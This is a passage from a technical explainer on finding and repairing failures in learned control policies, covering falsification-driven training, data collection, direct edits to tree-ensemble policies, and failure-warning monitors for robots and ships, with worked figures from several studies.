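The search can also run throughout training, so that the policy keeps learning from its current failures. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated ship that has to obey the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. For example, if two ships stay on a collision course for a minute, the one that must give way has to turn at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds.

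A ship that never meets another ship satisfies this rule without doing anything. The search therefore first steers a second ship towards an encounter, then tries to make the policy break the rule. The second ship has to obey its own rules. Each round of training adds 16 scenarios, and the search makes up to 320 attempts to find a violation in each. The policy trains on scenarios drawn at random from the latest 1,024.

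Müller and colleagues tested three search algorithms, with similar results. In 10,000 random scenarios, the policy from ordinary training obeyed the rules in 78% of encounters, compared with 89% to 90% for policies from the new method. In 10,000 scenarios found by the searches, the ordinary policy obeyed the rules in 36% of encounters, compared with 72% to 73% for the new method. This comparison favours the new method, because the scenarios came from its training. The random scenarios are better evidence, since they resemble the ones the ordinary policy trained on.

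The improvement came with a large drop in how often the policy reached its goal. In the random scenarios, the ordinary policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 44% to 47% for the new policies. The new policies also had encounters in more scenarios, 33% to 38% instead of 21%. As a result, the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. An operator who cares about violations per voyage would see little improvement, and far fewer voyages would reach their destination.

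### Collecting data where the policy is weak

If a policy learned from demonstrations, the engineer can record new ones under the conditions where it does badly. Majumdar and colleagues used predictive red teaming to choose three such conditions for their robot arm: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. They spent about an hour per condition recording about 100 demonstrations, then trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new.

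The success rate rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in these three conditions. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under other colours of light and table, for which Majumdar and colleagues had collected no data. Performance in normal conditions improved too. But the researchers did not compare this with adding 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the worst conditions.

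### Editing the policy directly

Retraining does not guarantee that a particular bad decision will change. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues provide that guarantee for policies made of decision trees instead of a neural network. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and ends at a *leaf*, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up each action's scores across all the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

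The repair starts from a list of faults, decisions that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. It looks for new leaf values v′ that differ as little as possible from the old values v:

minimise Σ |v′ − v| subject to T′(s, a) < max T′(s, b) for every fault (s, a),

where T′ is the new total score and the maximum is over all actions b other than a.

Suppose the real car decelerates at 7 m/s² and is 28.8 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Holding its speed for another step would leave 28.4 m, less than the 28.6 m it needs to stop, so holding is a fault. The policy adds the scores of two trees, which give 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for holding and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for braking, so the car holds. Lowering the first tree's score for holding from 0.5 to just under 0.3 makes the car brake. If the leaf containing that score covers all distances from 27 to 30 m, the car may now also brake at 29.5 m. A repair can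 correct faults the search missed, but it can also change decisions that were already fine.

Sometimes two states where the policy fails reach the same leaves but need different actions, so no leaf values can fix both. The program then adds a tree that separates them. Such a precise repair would be much harder in a neural network, where any weight may affect the decision in any state.

Cascioli and colleagues alternated between searching for faults and repairing them. On all but the smallest tasks, they tested the repaired policies from 10,000 starting states that the search had not used. In a task where a truck delivers packages along a line of locations, the share of starting states from which the policy could fail fell from 100% to 1.2%. A simpler repair that changed only the decisions found to be faulty left 95.3% unsafe, so most of the improvement came from generalisation. A separate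 verification program proved six of the 21 final policies safe. Most policies reached their goals at least as often as before, but on one block-stacking task the success rate fell from 92% to 37%.

The guarantee covers only the listed faults and ensures only that the policy takes a different action there. If the new action is also unsafe, a later search has to find it.

### Passing the same search and failing elsewhere

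A repaired policy may pass the search that found its failures and still fail in other situations. Suppose a search tests the car only at 20 m/s, and the repaired policy brakes earlier at that speed. A second search at 20 m/s finds no failures, but at 22 m/s the car still brakes at 26 m, although it needs 30.25 m to stop.

Kang and colleagues tested for this in their comparison of fuzzers. They fine-tuned the BipedalWalker policy on 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 normal steps. They drew each crash step ten times as often, so about half of the training samples came from crashes. They then ran every search for another 12 hours on each repaired policy. They also tested the repaired policies on 1,000 random cases set aside beforehand, 16 of which the original policy had failed. The first three columns of numbers give the change in crashes found.

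| Source of failures for repair | Same method | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Failures in 1,000 cases | Of these, passed before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | 16 | 14 |
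| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | 19 | 15 |

The repair that used QDFuzz's failures did best when QDFuzz itself tested the result, with 41.5% fewer crashes. But random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes than before the repair. Among the 1,000 cases, the repair fixed 12 of the 16 original failures and broke 15 cases that had passed.

Only the repair that used the failures SeqDivFuzz found reduced the number of crashes for all six methods, by between 2% and 79.5%. Kang and colleagues think this is because SeqDivFuzz discards cases that resemble earlier ones. Even so, the repaired policy failed 16 of the 1,000 cases, as many as the original, and 14 of those failures were new.

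These 1,000 cases are too few to measure small changes in the failure rate. With 12 cases fixed and 15 broken, the difference could easily be due to chance. After the repair that used failures from random testing, the 12-hour random search found fewer crashes, but failures among the 1,000 cases rose from 16 to 26. CureFuzz's own count, 804 both before and after, is also a poor measure of repair because it appears to be limited to one crash per starting case.

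Repeating the search and repair many times may not solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier attack had beaten it by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. The researchers trained KataGo against this attack, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, won 81% of games against it, again using a ring of stones.

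This result shows that a repaired policy's success against every known failure is weak evidence that it will withstand a new search. It does not show that a repaired robot will often fail in ordinary use, because an opponent that learns is a harsher test than wind or sensor noise.

A different method can find failures that the first one missed. On one of the truck tasks, Cascioli and colleagues' loop of fuzzing and repair left the policy unsafe from 29.3% of the test states. When they added the verification program, it found further unsafe rollouts. After more repairs, none of the test states was unsafe, and the program proved the policy safe.

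Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, warn that retraining overfits when the failures lack variety, and that old failures no longer represent a repaired policy's weaknesses. Their method alternates between updating a varied set of failures and updating a set of candidate policies. It starts with likely disturbances and gradually moves to rarer, more severe ones, while keeping the policies close to the original. In hardware tests, the repairs made a camera-guided policy up to five times as safe.

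Several methods try to keep repairs from breaking other behaviour. *AeroRSI* (2026) describes a drone policy whose repairs contain frequent turns, which it tends to copy into the rest of the flight. Its training therefore includes states that need no repair, where the policy learns to repeat its current action. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) creates extra failing cases by slightly changing the ones already found, and keeps the data from earlier rounds. *Kintsugi* (2026) accepts a repair only if it improves the target task without harming protected cases. Several candidate repairs failed this test, including some that fixed one run but broke another.

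An engineer can rerun the known failures to check whether a repair fixed them. Random cases set aside beforehand show whether the repair changed the overall failure rate, and a different search method may reveal that it fixed only the kinds of failure the first method finds. If the engineer uses these tests to choose the next repair, the tests become part of the training, so the final check needs new cases.

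### Training a warning system

Repairs don't eliminate every failure, so engineers also use recorded failures to train a *monitor*, a program that watches the policy and warns of a coming failure. Kang and colleagues trained one for BipedalWalker on 3,000 recordings, 30% of them from crashes. Each recording contained 25 steps of observations and actions, taken from the end of a rollout that crashed or from a random point in a successful one.

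They trained a separate monitor on each search method's crashes and tested it on the crashes from all six methods. Accuracy was above 95% in 27 of the 36 combinations and never below 93%, so the crashes that different methods find seem to share warning signs. But an accurate monitor can still miss many crashes. The one trained on crashes from random testing was 93.2% accurate on CureFuzz's crashes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24%. Since 30% of the recordings were crashes, it must have missed about 22% of the crashes.

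Accuracy is even less informative when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 rollouts, and a monitor catches every failure and raises a false alarm in 0.24% of successful rollouts. In 100,000 rollouts there are 10 failures and about 240 false alarms, so only 4% of the alarms are real. The monitor's accuracy is 99.76%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99%. At 5.16%, the highest false-alarm rate Kang and colleagues measured, the monitor would raise about 5,160 false alarms for the same 10 failures.

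A monitor in use would probably raise more false alarms, because it has to check each rollout repeatedly. A 300-step rollout contains 12 separate 25-step stretches. If each stretch had an independent 0.24% chance of a false alarm, about 2.8% of successful rollouts would have at least one.

Other tests suggest that monitoring real robots is harder. *ReAP* (2026) compares seven monitors on folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. It uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on failures and on successes, which does not depend on how rare failures are. The monitors scored between 0.51 and 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. A monitor can also get worse when conditions change. In simulated tests in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that keeps learning while in use raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful episodes, but in 19% to 37% when several conditions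 changed together.

Combining monitors can catch more kinds of failure, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that if any single monitor can trigger the alarm, false alarms may also increase.

A correct warning can still come too late. Kang and colleagues' recordings end at the crash, so the robot may already be falling when the monitor recognises the problem. Similarly, if a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, a warning 10 m from the wall comes too late for braking to prevent the crash. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore argues for testing a monitor together with the action that its alarm triggers. Many false alarms may be acceptable if each causes only a brief pause in a warehouse, but a false alarm that triggers emergency braking on a motorway can itself cause a crash.
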